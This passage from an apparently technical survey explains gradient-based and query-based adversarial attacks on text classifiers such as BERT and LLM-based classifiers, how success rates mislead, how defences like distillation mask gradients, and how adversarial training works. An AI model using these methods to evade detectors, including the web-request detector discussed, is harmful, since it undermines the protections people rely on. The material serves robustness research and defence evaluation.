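GBDA is slow, taking about 20 seconds per text on Guo and colleagues' hardware. For a story of 40 tokens, Θ has 1.2 million entries, although a successful attack usually changes only a few words. GBDA can replace tokens but cannot insert or delete them. It also needs a language model that uses the same tokens as the classifier, and Guo and colleagues had to train one for BERT.

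### TextGrad: choosing where to change and what to write

In *TEXTGRAD*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) wanted an equivalent of projected gradient descent for text, with a firm limit on the number of changes. Their attack, TextGrad, first narrows the choice of words using a masked language model, which predicts missing words from their context. Given the original sentence, the model proposes up to 50 tokens for each position. Filters then remove antonyms, function words and word fragments, and the attack may replace only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

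Two sets of variables describe an attack on the sentence. For each position i, zᵢ is 1 if the attack changes the token there and 0 if it does not. The list uᵢ has a 1 for the chosen replacement and zeros for the other candidates. The cap on changed tokens requires z₁ + z₂ + … ≤ k. TextGrad lets these variables take any value between 0 and 1 and treats them as probabilities. If z for "good" is 0.6, and u gives "fine" 0.25 and "passable" 0.75, a random draw keeps "good" 40 per cent of the time, replaces it with "fine" 15 per cent and with "passable" 45 per cent.

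In each of the attack's 20 steps, TextGrad draws 20 altered sentences from the current probabilities and runs the classifier on them. It calculates the gradient of the loss for each sentence with respect to z and u, treating both as continuous, and averages the gradients. It then scales the average gradients to length 1 and moves z and u against them with a step size of 0.8. Finally, it projects z and u back to values that respect the limits.

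For z, projection begins by clipping every value to between 0 and 1. If the sum is still more than k, the attack subtracts the same amount from every value and clips again, with the amount chosen to make the sum exactly k. For example, suppose k = 1 and a step produces z = (0.9, 0.8, 0.3). Subtracting 0.35 and clipping gives (0.55, 0.45, 0). The lowest value becomes 0, and the other two keep their order. Because the cap applies to the sum of the probabilities, a random draw can still select more than k positions. In this example, it selects two about a quarter of the time. The attacker therefore has to check that each final text changes at most k positions.

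TextGrad's loss is the margin, with a floor at zero, plus a fluency term that measures how much less likely each new token is than the one it replaces under the masked language model. Hou and colleagues chose the margin over cross-entropy because the floor lets the attack optimize only fluency once the label has changed, much as the Carlini-Wagner attack then minimizes only distance.

After the last step, TextGrad draws 20 sentences. Among those that fool the classifier, it keeps the one with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. If none succeeds, it starts again from different initial values, up to ten times. Most attacks succeeded with at most one restart.

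### What the better search gained

Hou and colleagues compared TextGrad with three query-based attacks: TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE-R (the version of BAE that only replaces words). Query-based attacks run the classifier on many altered texts and compare its scores, without using gradients. Hou and colleagues also built a query-based attack called Greedy, and used TextGrad's method to generate candidate words for both Greedy and HotFlip. The table shows the results on SST-2, the two-class version of SST, for an ordinarily trained BERT classifier. Every attack except GBDA could change at most 25 per cent of the words.

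| Attack | Uses gradients | Success rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | yes | **93.5%** | **266** |
| Greedy | no | 87.8% | 428 |
| BAE-R | no | 86.6% | 287 |
| BERT-Attack | no | 86.4% | 411 |
| GBDA | yes | 85.7% | 314 |
| TextFooler | no | 82.8% | 431 |
| HotFlip | yes | 56.1% | 278 |

The rows for TextGrad, Greedy and HotFlip are the most informative because these attacks draw their candidate words from the same source. Using a single linear estimate per swap does more than 30 points worse than trying the swaps out. Gradients beat trial and error only when the attack samples real sentences and revises its choices many times. HotFlip's 56.1 per cent here is also far higher than its original 2 per cent for words. The classifiers differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the looser choice of words and the larger number of swaps.

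Tests that removed parts of TextGrad support the same conclusion. Without restarts, its success rate on SST-2 fell from 93.5 to 90.3 per cent. Without restarts or the sampling step, it fell to 78.3 per cent, below every query-based attack in the table. On AG News, the success rate fell from 74.5 to 68.9 per cent without restarts, and to 54.2 per cent without either.

TextGrad took an average of 3.7 seconds per SST-2 sentence, compared with 11.4 for GBDA and 1.0 for TextFooler. It was not the most effective attack in every test. On AG News with BERT, a query-based attack that uses Bayesian optimisation succeeded on 74.7 per cent of stories, slightly more than TextGrad, and produced text with half the perplexity.

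The cap on changed words limits the size of the perturbation, as ε does for images. Hou and colleagues measured attack success on SST-2 at six values of this cap.

| Share of words the attack may change | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 31.6 | 56.8 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 93.5 | 95.8 |
| BERT-Attack | 19.4 | 44.0 | 72.4 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 92.0 |
| TextFooler | 14.6 | 42.7 | 62.8 | 75.4 | 82.8 | 86.7 |
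| HotFlip | 9.3 | 27.5 | 39.8 | 49.7 | 56.1 | 60.0 |

In a 20-word sentence, a cap of 5 per cent lets an attack change one word, and a cap of 30 per cent lets it change six. At the 5 per cent cap, TextGrad succeeds more than twice as often as TextFooler. At 30 per cent, the gap shrinks to nine percentage points because so many combinations of substitutions work that a weaker search also finds one. Comparing attacks at a low cap therefore better measures the quality of their searches.

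### Other attacks that borrow from images

In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) designed an attack of the same name for translation and summarisation models. It still alters embeddings but changes how it converts them back to words. They first tried rounding the altered embeddings to words only at the end, but this failed on all 100 news texts when they tried to force a chosen keyword into the summary. Seq2Sick therefore projects each altered embedding onto a real word at every step, as projected gradient descent projects a point back inside its limit.

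This works only if the steps are long enough that the result doesn't round back to the original word. In the film example, an L2 step of 0.5 along the gradient ends slightly closer to "passable" than to "good", so the word changes. Cheng and colleagues also added a penalty for the distance to the nearest real word, which makes the search less likely to end up far from any real word.

Seq2Sick borrows the Carlini-Wagner attack's margin loss, which it applies to the words of the output, and its weighted penalty on the size of the change, but it measures that size differently. Cheng and colleagues found that penalising the squared L2 length alters almost every word, so they add up the unsquared lengths of the changes to the individual words, a technique known as group lasso. Suppose that 25 words each have as much influence as "good". Spreading the change evenly across them gives a squared length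 of 0.008, while putting it all on one word gives 0.2, so the squared penalty strongly favours spreading. The sum of the unsquared lengths is 0.447 in both cases, so if one word has slightly more influence than the others, changing that word alone gives the smallest penalty.

On a set of newspaper sentences, Seq2Sick changed 2.2 words on average and, in 86 per cent of cases, obtained a summary that differed from the original summary at every position. The substitutions were often absurd, such as changing "among asia's leaders" to "among lynn's leaders".

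*T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) adds a sentence to the original text without changing the existing words. One network encodes a starting sentence as a list of numbers, following its grammatical structure. T3 then alters these numbers with the targeted Carlini-Wagner search, almost unchanged, and a second network turns the result back into a sentence with the same structure. One version alters the numbers for individual words, and another alters those for the whole sentence. In one example, "I had an emergency situation" became "I had an appalled situation".

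Wang and colleagues tried to make classifiers give five stars to low-rated Yelp reviews and one star to high-rated ones. Against BERT, the word version of T3 produced the target rating for 99.0 per cent of reviews. Seq2Sick, adapted to classification and limited to editing an added sentence, did so for 97.4 per cent. Both figures are high partly because an added sentence can express an opinion of its own, which a swapped synonym normally cannot.

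Charmer, the attack in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, keeps the margin loss and the search for the smallest change but doesn't use gradients. It puts a space at each possible position in the text, one at a time, and measures how the margin changes. At the 20 most sensitive positions, it then tries every character, as well as deletion, and keeps the best single edit, repeating the process until the label changes. On BERT, it fooled the SST-2 classifier every time with an average of 1.5 edits, and the AG News classifier 98.5 per cent of the time with an average of 3.7. A version based on projected gradients did worse.

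### How the older results have held up

The same 2024 paper reran several older attacks with their default settings. The next table compares its AG News results with those of Guo and colleagues and Hou and colleagues. All figures are success rates against BERT, and those in the first column are calculated from the accuracies before and after each attack.

| Attack | Guo and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Charmer paper |
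|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 97.4% | 70.3% | 42.1% |
| BERT-Attack | 88.9% | 62.4% | 29.9% |
| TextFooler | 86.8% | 59.4% | 79.0% |
| TextGrad | – | 74.5% | 85.9% |

The first and last columns both concern a public BERT classifier from the TextAttack library, so differences between classifiers are unlikely to explain the fall from 97.4 to 42.1 per cent. The attack's settings are a more likely explanation. Hou and colleagues used the largest weight on GBDA's meaning penalty for AG News, because smaller ones gave poor text. In the 2024 test, GBDA's altered stories had an average similarity of 0.93 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.82 in Guo and colleagues' own test. This suggests that the 2024 test also used a heavier penalty, which would make it harder for the attack to succeed.

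TextGrad's results were more stable. Its success rate on SST-2 was 94.0 per cent in the 2024 test, almost the same as before. But TextFooler overtook it, rising from 82.8 to 95.2 per cent, probably because its default settings don't cap the number of changed words, whereas Hou and colleagues had limited it to changing at most a quarter of the words. TextGrad's lead over the query-based attacks thus depends on applying the same cap to every attack.

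In work from 2025 and 2026, attacks often use the gradient only to decide which words to change. A2T, which produced the earlier example about the vote on space tours, ranks words by the size of their gradients and then tries replacements that are close in an embedding space built to keep synonyms together. *Breaking BERT* (2025) uses a similar attack on a classifier of negative tweets. For each ranked word, it looks up synonyms with the same part of speech and runs the classifier on each new version. If no synonym changes the label, it keeps the one that most lowers the confidence in "negative" and moves on to the next word. Running the classifier on each version avoids HotFlip's main weakness, which is its reliance on a linear estimate to predict the effect of a large jump.

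The ranking still gives an advantage. *WADBERT* (2026) tests a BERT-based detector of malicious web requests against a version of A2T and four query-based attacks. A2T had the highest success rate on both datasets, and TextFooler had the lowest. The detector's accuracy stayed between 63 and 84 per cent across all the attacks. The success rates do not account for whether an altered request still works as an attack on the website.

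Other recent attacks assume that the attacker cannot obtain gradients from the target. *SEP-Attack* (2026) uses a group of substitute models to find promising synonym swaps, then tries a set of the resulting texts on the real target. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* uses a genetic algorithm to mutate and recombine altered texts. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) allow only 100 queries per text, each of which returns a label without a score. Their attack searches for a small set of words that keeps the prediction the same even when the other words change, and then replaces those words. In a short film review, these might be "great" and "character". They tested it on classifiers built from the language models Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 as well as on BERT. They cite HotFlip, GBDA and TextGrad as background but compare PivotAttack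 only with other label-only attacks, so their results do not show how much an attacker would gain from having gradients.

The last table compares the attacks for text with the two image attacks they draw on.

| Method | Variables | Loss | Budget | Iteration | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Iterative Method | change to each entry of the embeddings | cross-entropy | L∞ limit ε | sign steps with clipping | embeddings |
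| Carlini-Wagner L2 | change to the embeddings | margin | none; penalty on squared length | Adam, repeated for each c | embeddings |
| HotFlip | sequence of swaps | cross-entropy | cap on swaps | beam search with a new gradient after each swap | text |
| GBDA | probability of every token at every position | margin | none; penalties for fluency and meaning | Adam on random samples | text |
| TextGrad | probabilities of positions and of candidate words | margin plus fluency penalty | cap on changed words | projected steps on random samples, with restarts | text |
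| Seq2Sick | change to the embeddings | margin for the output words | none; penalty on the summed lengths | gradient steps, each projected onto real words | text |
| T3 | change to an encoded sentence | margin | none; penalty on length | gradient descent | text with an added sentence |
| Charmer | character edits | margin | cap on edits | best single edit each time, without gradients | text |

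## What an attack's success rate shows

GBDA fooled a public BERT classifier on 97.4 per cent of news stories in one paper and 42.1 per cent in another. A success rate therefore means little until we know which texts the researchers attacked, how much the attack could change, how many tries it had, and whether a reader would still give the altered text its original label.

### Success rate, robust accuracy and distance

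Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 texts correctly, and an attack then changes the label of 60 of those 80. Several percentages describe this result.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80/100 | 80% |
| Robust accuracy | 20/100 | 20% |
| Changed labels, among texts first labelled correctly | 60/80 | 75% |
| Changed labels, among all texts | 60/100 | 60% |
| Wrong labels after the attack, among all texts | 80/100 | 80% |

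Any of the last three could appear in a paper as the attack's success rate. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, attack only texts that the classifier labels correctly, so they would report 75 per cent. With this denominator, the figures are linked by a simple formula:

attack success rate = 1 − robust accuracy / clean accuracy

An attack's success rate alone does not show how good the classifier was. If a classifier labels 40 of 100 texts correctly and the attack changes its output on 30 of those 40, the success rate is 75 per cent but robust accuracy is only 10 per cent. Low robust accuracy, in turn, may come from a poor classifier rather than a strong attack. The three figures are accuracy on the original texts, success rate and robust accuracy, and readers can calculate any one of them from the other two.

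The choice of inputs also affects average distances. Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, including those the network already mislabelled, but on ImageNet they used only images the network had labelled correctly. The network mislabelled a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images, and each of these counted as a distance of zero in the easiest-target average. Leaving them out would raise that average from 0.17 to about 0.21.

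### From distances to success rates

In an invented example, a classifier labels ten texts correctly, and the smallest changes that fool it have lengths 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0. An attack that always finds the smallest change would have the following success rates, if a change exactly as long as the limit counts as a success.

| Limit ε | Successes | Success rate | Average change among successes |
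|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 30% | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 60% | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 80% | 0.41 |
| none | 10 | 100% | 0.65 |

Carlini and Wagner's success rate of 100 per cent belongs in the last row, because they set no limit on the change. Without a limit, even replacing the image with a picture of the target class would count as a success. The rate shows that their search found an adversarial example every time, but how good the search was depends on the distances between the original and altered images. A success rate of 60 per cent at ε = 0.5 may come from an equally strong attack on an equally weak classifier.

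Converting one kind of result into the other requires the distance for each text, but Carlini and Wagner published averages. If all ten texts had a smallest change of 0.65, the average would be the same as before, but the success rate would be zero at ε = 0.5 and 100 per cent at ε = 1.0.

However, the average distance does guarantee a minimum success rate. Distances cannot be negative, so if more than half of them were over twice the average, those alone would raise the average above its actual value. At least half must therefore be within twice the average. In general, the share of inputs that need a change larger than ε is at most the average divided by ε. With random targets on MNIST, the average was 1.76, so a limit of 3.52 would have given a success rate of at least 50 per cent.

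The last column of the table rises with the success rate because a looser limit adds harder texts to the successes. Averages over successes alone are therefore comparable only when success rates are similar.

The same conversion works for text if the limit is the share of words an attack may change, as in the tests where TextGrad's success rate rose from 31.6 to 95.8 per cent. But counting the changed words does not show whether the new words fit the context.

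### Whether the altered text still means the same

Morris and colleagues list four things that an attack on text may have to do: preserve the meaning, keep the grammar correct, change few characters, and avoid looking altered. The attacker's purpose determines which of these matter. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. People who download an illegal document may not mind that the uploader altered it, as long as the content is the same.

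Preserving a text's meaning usually preserves its label, but not always. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but could rightly change the label if the task is to tell Early Modern English from modern English. Conversely, moving the vote on space tours from Wednesday to Thursday changes the story's meaning but not its topic.

Morris and colleagues tested two attacks that swap words for synonyms. They ran TextFooler against BERT and a genetic attack against an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of at least 4 as the standard. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors than in the originals for 50 per cent of TextFooler's texts and 32 per cent of the genetic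 attack's. Judges who saw a mixture of real sentences and TextFooler's sentences told them apart 69.2 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, who designed the genetic attack, had reported more favourable results in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). People classified the attack's texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. Both studies may be right, because they tested different things. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning.

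In one successful attack, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative. Many readers would agree with the new label. In that case, the classifier has correctly labeled a different review, and the attack has not exposed a weakness.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the required cosine similarity between the embeddings of the old and new words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the encodings of the two whole texts, and rejected any swap that introduced a grammatical error. They chose both thresholds using human ratings. The next table shows the results against BERT. MR is a collection of sentences from film reviews, and MNLI, like SNLI, consists of sentence pairs.

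| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved, original TextFooler (1–5) | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning preserved, strict version (1–5) | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Success rate, original TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success rate, strict version | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

The requirement that individual words be similar made the most difference. Removing it raised the strict version's success rate to between 53 and 87 per cent, while removing the grammar check raised the rate by only about one percentage point.

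The strict figures of 5 to 15 per cent are better read as a rough lower estimate of how often an attacker can succeed with a faithful rewrite, and the original figures as far too high. A similarity threshold of 0.9 also rejects many good synonyms, because an embedding only approximates meaning. A direct estimate would multiply the success rate by the share of altered texts that fool the classifier but to which people still give the original label. If an attack fools the classifier on 90 per cent of texts and people keep the original label for half of those, its valid success rate is 45 per cent.

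Lenient rules can also make one search method look better than another. TextFooler's published success rates were higher than the genetic attack's, which suggested that TextFooler had the better search. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same rules, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0 against 91.1 per cent under TextFooler's rules and 12.0 against 10.6 per cent under the strict ones, but it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

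Xu and colleagues asked crowd workers a more direct question, whether a text's sentiment was positive, negative or impossible to tell. They showed the workers each altered text without its original, and used 50 unaltered texts as a baseline. TextFooler and HotFlip preserved the sentiment better than TYC, but all three attacks lost some of it in fooling the classifier. Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the original sentiment.

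### A low success rate that meant little: defensive distillation

Invalid texts make a classifier look weaker than it is, and a poor search makes it look stronger. The best-known example of a poor search concerns defensive distillation, a way of training image classifiers that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed as a defence. It divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax:

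pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …)

A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defender trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for every training image. A handwritten 7 might get 80 per cent for "7" and 20 per cent for "1". The defender then trains a second network of the same shape to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 before using the network. The softer labels were meant to stop the network from fitting its training images too closely and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples lie.

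Defensive distillation looked excellent in early results. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, report that on MNIST it cut the success rate of their own attack, which repeatedly picks the pair of pixels that most favours the target class and turns each fully on or off, from 97 to 0.45 per cent. The success rate of the fast gradient sign method, with ε = 0.3, fell from 88.03 per cent to less than 1.5 per cent. The protection also seemed to grow with the temperature, T. Carlini and Wagner cite attack success rates from the original work, which were 91 per cent at T = 1, 24 per cent at T = 5 and 0.5 per cent at T = 100.

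The change of temperature explains these numbers. During training, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network has to learn logits about 100 times larger to give confident answers. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's ten logits added up to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. Suppose the correct class leads the next one by 500. At T = 100 the lead counts as 5, and the runner-up gets exp(−5), or 0.7 per cent, of the winner's probability. At T = 1 it gets exp(−500), which the computer rounds to zero, so the gradient vanishes as it did when the film classifier's margin was 100 times larger. But dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which is largest, so resetting the temperature makes the gradient vanish without moving any decision boundary.

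Taking gradients of the logits avoids this rounding, but the pixel attack still failed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the failure to the attack's rule for choosing pixels, which treats a change in any logit as equally important. Raising a logit from −100 to −80 has almost no effect on the probabilities, yet the attack may reject a useful pixel because of it. Larger logits make this fault worse. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again, took gradients of the resulting probabilities, and simplified the rule. Against the distilled network, the modified attack succeeded on 96.4 per cent of images and changed 4.7 per cent of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86 per cent. They warn that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to the distilled network.

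Their L2 attack needed no such repair, because the margin loss uses the logits directly. It succeeded on every image, with these average distances.

| | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

Distillation raised the random-target distance by a quarter on MNIST and by about 80 per cent on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's statement that it added almost no value is fair for MNIST but understates the increase on CIFAR-10. Still, a distance of 0.60 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each colour value by fewer than three brightness levels out of 255. When Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100, temperature had no relation to the average distance (the correlation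 was −0.05), so the apparent benefit of higher temperatures came entirely from using the older attack.

The success rates of 0.5 and 100 per cent differ partly because the older attack stopped after changing 112 pixels, while the L2 attack had no such limit. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack allows a fairer comparison because it also counts pixels. On distilled MNIST networks with random targets, it changed 19 pixels on average. With that average, at most 19/112 of the images, or 17 per cent, can have needed more than 112 changes, so its success rate within the older attack's limit was at least 83 per cent.

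### Checking whether the search has failed

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one successful method to break a defence, while its designers must show that no method can succeed. They examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine-learning conference accepted in 2018. Seven relied on gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to the attacker but does not remove the adversarial examples. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Accuracy fell to zero for four defences and to 5 and 9 per cent for two more, while the last kept 55 per cent.

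Defences masked their gradients in several ways, and attackers needed a different method for each. Some defences clean the image with a step that has no useful gradient. The attacker can run that step normally when computing the label, but treat it as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. Others alter the image or the network at random, which makes any single gradient unreliable, so the attacker averages gradients over many random draws. Others pass the image through a long chain of computations that makes the gradient vanish or explode, so the attacker searches over a different set of variables that avoids the chain.

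Defences for text could mask gradients in the same way. For example, a spelling corrector in front of a classifier has no gradient because its output is a list of words, which cannot change gradually. An attacker could run the corrector on the text but leave it out when calculating the gradient.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient attack is failing for reasons of this kind.

| Sign | Why it suggests a failed search |
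|---|---|
| A one-step attack does better than an iterative one | The iterative attack has probably got stuck |
| An attack without access to the model does better than a white-box attack | The white-box attacker could have used the same method |
| With no limit on the change, success stays below 100% | The attacker could turn the input into one from another class |
| Random changes succeed where the gradient attack fails | Adversarial examples exist within the limit, and the attack missed them |
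| A much larger limit does not raise the success rate | The larger limit still permits every smaller change |

A related check is to add steps, which can't weaken an attack that keeps the best point it has found.

These signs can appear even without a defence, as they did when the Basic Iterative Method stalled on ImageNet. They therefore show that something is wrong with the attack, and the researcher still has to find the cause.

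Testing a text attack without a limit on its changes is informative only if the attacker can replace every word with any word in the vocabulary, because the attacker could then write a text that plainly belongs to another class. If each replacement must be one of 50 approved candidates, the attack may be unable to reach a success rate of 100 per cent.

Passing all five checks does not prove that a defence works. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object that researchers had begun to treat the list as sufficient. They focus on defences that add random noise inside the network, and argue that the five signs do not cover every case of masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues had themselves said that the list might be incomplete.

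A researcher therefore also needs an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. After breaking distillation, Carlini and Wagner advised anyone whose defence stops an attack to find out why the attack failed and whether a small change would make it work.

### Transfer between models

An attacker who can't get useful gradients from a model can make adversarial examples on another model and use them against the first. Carlini and Wagner also tried this on distillation, testing adversarial digits made against an ordinary network on a distilled one. With a required lead of κ = 40, nearly all of them worked. Against a second ordinary network, κ = 20 had been enough, so distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it. Carlini and Wagner argue that any real defence must stop transfer, since otherwise an attacker can make the examples on a model that is easier to attack.

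Xu and colleagues found that the lead has a similar effect in text. They tested a BERT classifier on adversarial reviews made against older types of network. TextFooler, the best of the attacks by most of their other measures, fooled BERT least often, and TYC fooled it most often. TextFooler changes as few words as possible and stops just across the boundary, where the two classes' scores are almost equal. Another model's boundary is in a slightly different place, so a text that barely fools one model often fails to fool another.

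More recent attacks transfer much better. *SEP-Attack*, the 2026 method that prepares texts on substitute models, counts an attack as successful if the target labels the original text correctly but mislabels at least one of up to ten altered versions. Against BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network, its success rates ranged from 58.8 per cent on AG News to 99.5 per cent on IMDB reviews. In tests of commercial sentiment services on only 100 Yelp reviews, its success rates were 64.1 per cent against Alibaba Cloud and 75.3 per cent against Google Cloud.

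The next table adds three language models. It gives the percentages for clean accuracy, success rate, and accuracy after the attack, which is calculated from the first two.

| Target | AG News: clean | Success | After | Yelp: clean | Success | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.0 | 58.8 | 38.3 | 97.1 | 93.0 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 81.6 | 38.7 | 50.0 | 94.2 | 65.0 | 33.0 |
| Mistral (7B) | 75.0 | 41.6 | 43.8 | 93.6 | 72.9 | 25.4 |
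| GPT-3.5 | 82.4 | 32.3 | 55.8 | 95.0 | 64.4 | 33.8 |

BERT is the most accurate classifier before the attack and the least accurate after it. This does not show that the language models are more robust, because two of the substitutes were close relatives of BERT and none was a large language model. An attacker with better-matched substitutes might do more damage to the language models. All three language models are also far behind those of late 2026. Two older transfer attacks succeeded on only 9 to 22 per cent of texts against the same three models, so testing with only those attacks would have made the models look much safer.

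*SEP-Attack* also tested SHIELD, a defence that combines several prediction heads with random weights. Limited to 100 queries per review, TextFooler fooled the defended model on 4.1 per cent of IMDB reviews. This is weak evidence that SHIELD works, because TextFooler fooled an undefended BERT on only 7.1 per cent under the same limit. The transferred texts fooled SHIELD on 97.9 per cent of reviews.

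### An ensemble of embedding sizes

Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, proposed a defence that depends on adversarial examples transferring poorly between classifiers. They trained ten LSTM classifiers with embedding sizes from 100 to 1,100 and attacked each with a method based on TextFooler. They gave the altered texts to the other nine classifiers, and to ensembles of three or five classifiers with different embedding sizes. Some ensembles took a majority vote, and others weighted the votes by the classifiers' probabilities. The results on IMDB reviews follow, with averages calculated from the published figures.

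| Classifier that labels the altered texts | Accuracy, range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The one that the attack targeted | 22–33% | 27.0% |
| A single classifier with another embedding size | 68–86% | 77.1% |
| Ensemble of three, majority vote | 64–86% | 77.8% |
| Ensemble of five, majority vote | 68–83% | 77.1% |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that attacks work only when the embedding sizes match, and that ensembles are a promising defence. The averages suggest a simpler explanation, that an attack works mainly on the classifier it targets, because the ensembles did no better than a single classifier that the attack had not targeted. On unaltered reviews, the ensembles were slightly more accurate than the single classifiers, at 95 to 97 per cent against 91 to 95. The effect was much smaller on a collection of tweets, where the targeted classifiers kept 56 to 67 per cent accuracy,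 the other single classifiers 65 to 75, and the ensembles 68 to 74.

The experiment also can't show that embedding size explains the poor transfer, because the other classifiers differ from the attack's target in both embedding size and training run. A control would be a second classifier with the same embedding size and a different random start. Adversarial texts might transfer just as poorly to that one, especially since TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes. When Kurakin and colleagues tried such a control with images, only 46 per cent of the basic iterative examples that fooled the first model also fooled the second.

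Most importantly, the attacks were not adaptive. Chattopadhyay and colleagues made every altered text against a single classifier and never ran the attack on a whole ensemble. The method would work on an ensemble too, since it needs only the target's scores. An attacker could delete each word in turn, see how the ensemble's combined score changes, and choose the synonyms that lower that score most. Each query would require running three or five classifiers instead of one.

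A majority vote of three classifiers is almost as easy to attack. Suppose their margins are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2. An attack on the first alone might stop when the margins are −0.1, 0.7 and 1.0, and the ensemble would keep the original label by two votes to one. The vote changes once the middle margin falls below zero, because two of the three are then negative. An adaptive attack would therefore lower the middle margin until it crossed zero.

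## Adversarial training with altered embeddings

Adversarial training runs an attack while the classifier is still learning and teaches it the right label for whatever the attack finds. The cheapest version for text alters the embeddings and never turns them back into words. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average of ( maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε )

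Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for the input, y for its label and L for the loss. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change within the budget that raises the loss most, and in the outer problem, the defender chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

If the highest loss for a text anywhere within the budget is below log 2 (about 0.693), the model always gives the correct class more than half of the probability, so no allowed change can alter the predicted label. This guarantee requires finding the true maximum, which a gradient attack may miss.

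### One training step

With projected gradient descent as the inner attack, a training step on embeddings goes as follows.

1. Take a small batch of labelled texts and look up their embeddings.
2. Choose a random perturbation δ within the budget for each text.
3. Run the classifier on the altered embeddings and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, leaving the weights alone.
4. Move δ a distance α along this gradient, and project it back if it exceeds the budget.
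5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack has taken K steps.
6. Run the classifier on the final altered embeddings, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to lower the loss.

The next batch needs new perturbations because the old ones were made for weights that have since changed. Many versions also train on the unaltered texts so that the classifier does not get worse at ordinary inputs.

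### Why the inner attack is short

Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass, the same work as an ordinary training step. Training with three attack steps before each update therefore takes four times as much work as ordinary training. A full Carlini-Wagner search takes 200,000 steps for each text, and *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) runs searches of this length on image classifiers. If ordinary training took an hour, training with three attack steps would take about four hours, and training with the full search would take nearly 23 years. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) suggests fixing c to speed up the attack, but with a fixed c and 100 optimiser steps, training would still take more than four days.

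The search also solves a different problem from training, which needs the point within the budget where the loss is highest. For "good film", the search looks for the smallest change that reaches the boundary, which has a length of 0.447. A budget of 0.3 doesn't allow this change. With a budget of 0.6, the search would stop at the boundary, where the loss is 0.69, although the loss reaches 0.88 elsewhere within the budget.

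A more accurate inner attack has limited value because the next update changes the weights. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levelled off after a small number of projected steps. But too few steps can be harmful. Zhu and colleagues cite work on images in which training with few steps left a highly irregular loss surface that stronger attacks could exploit.

### What the training penalises

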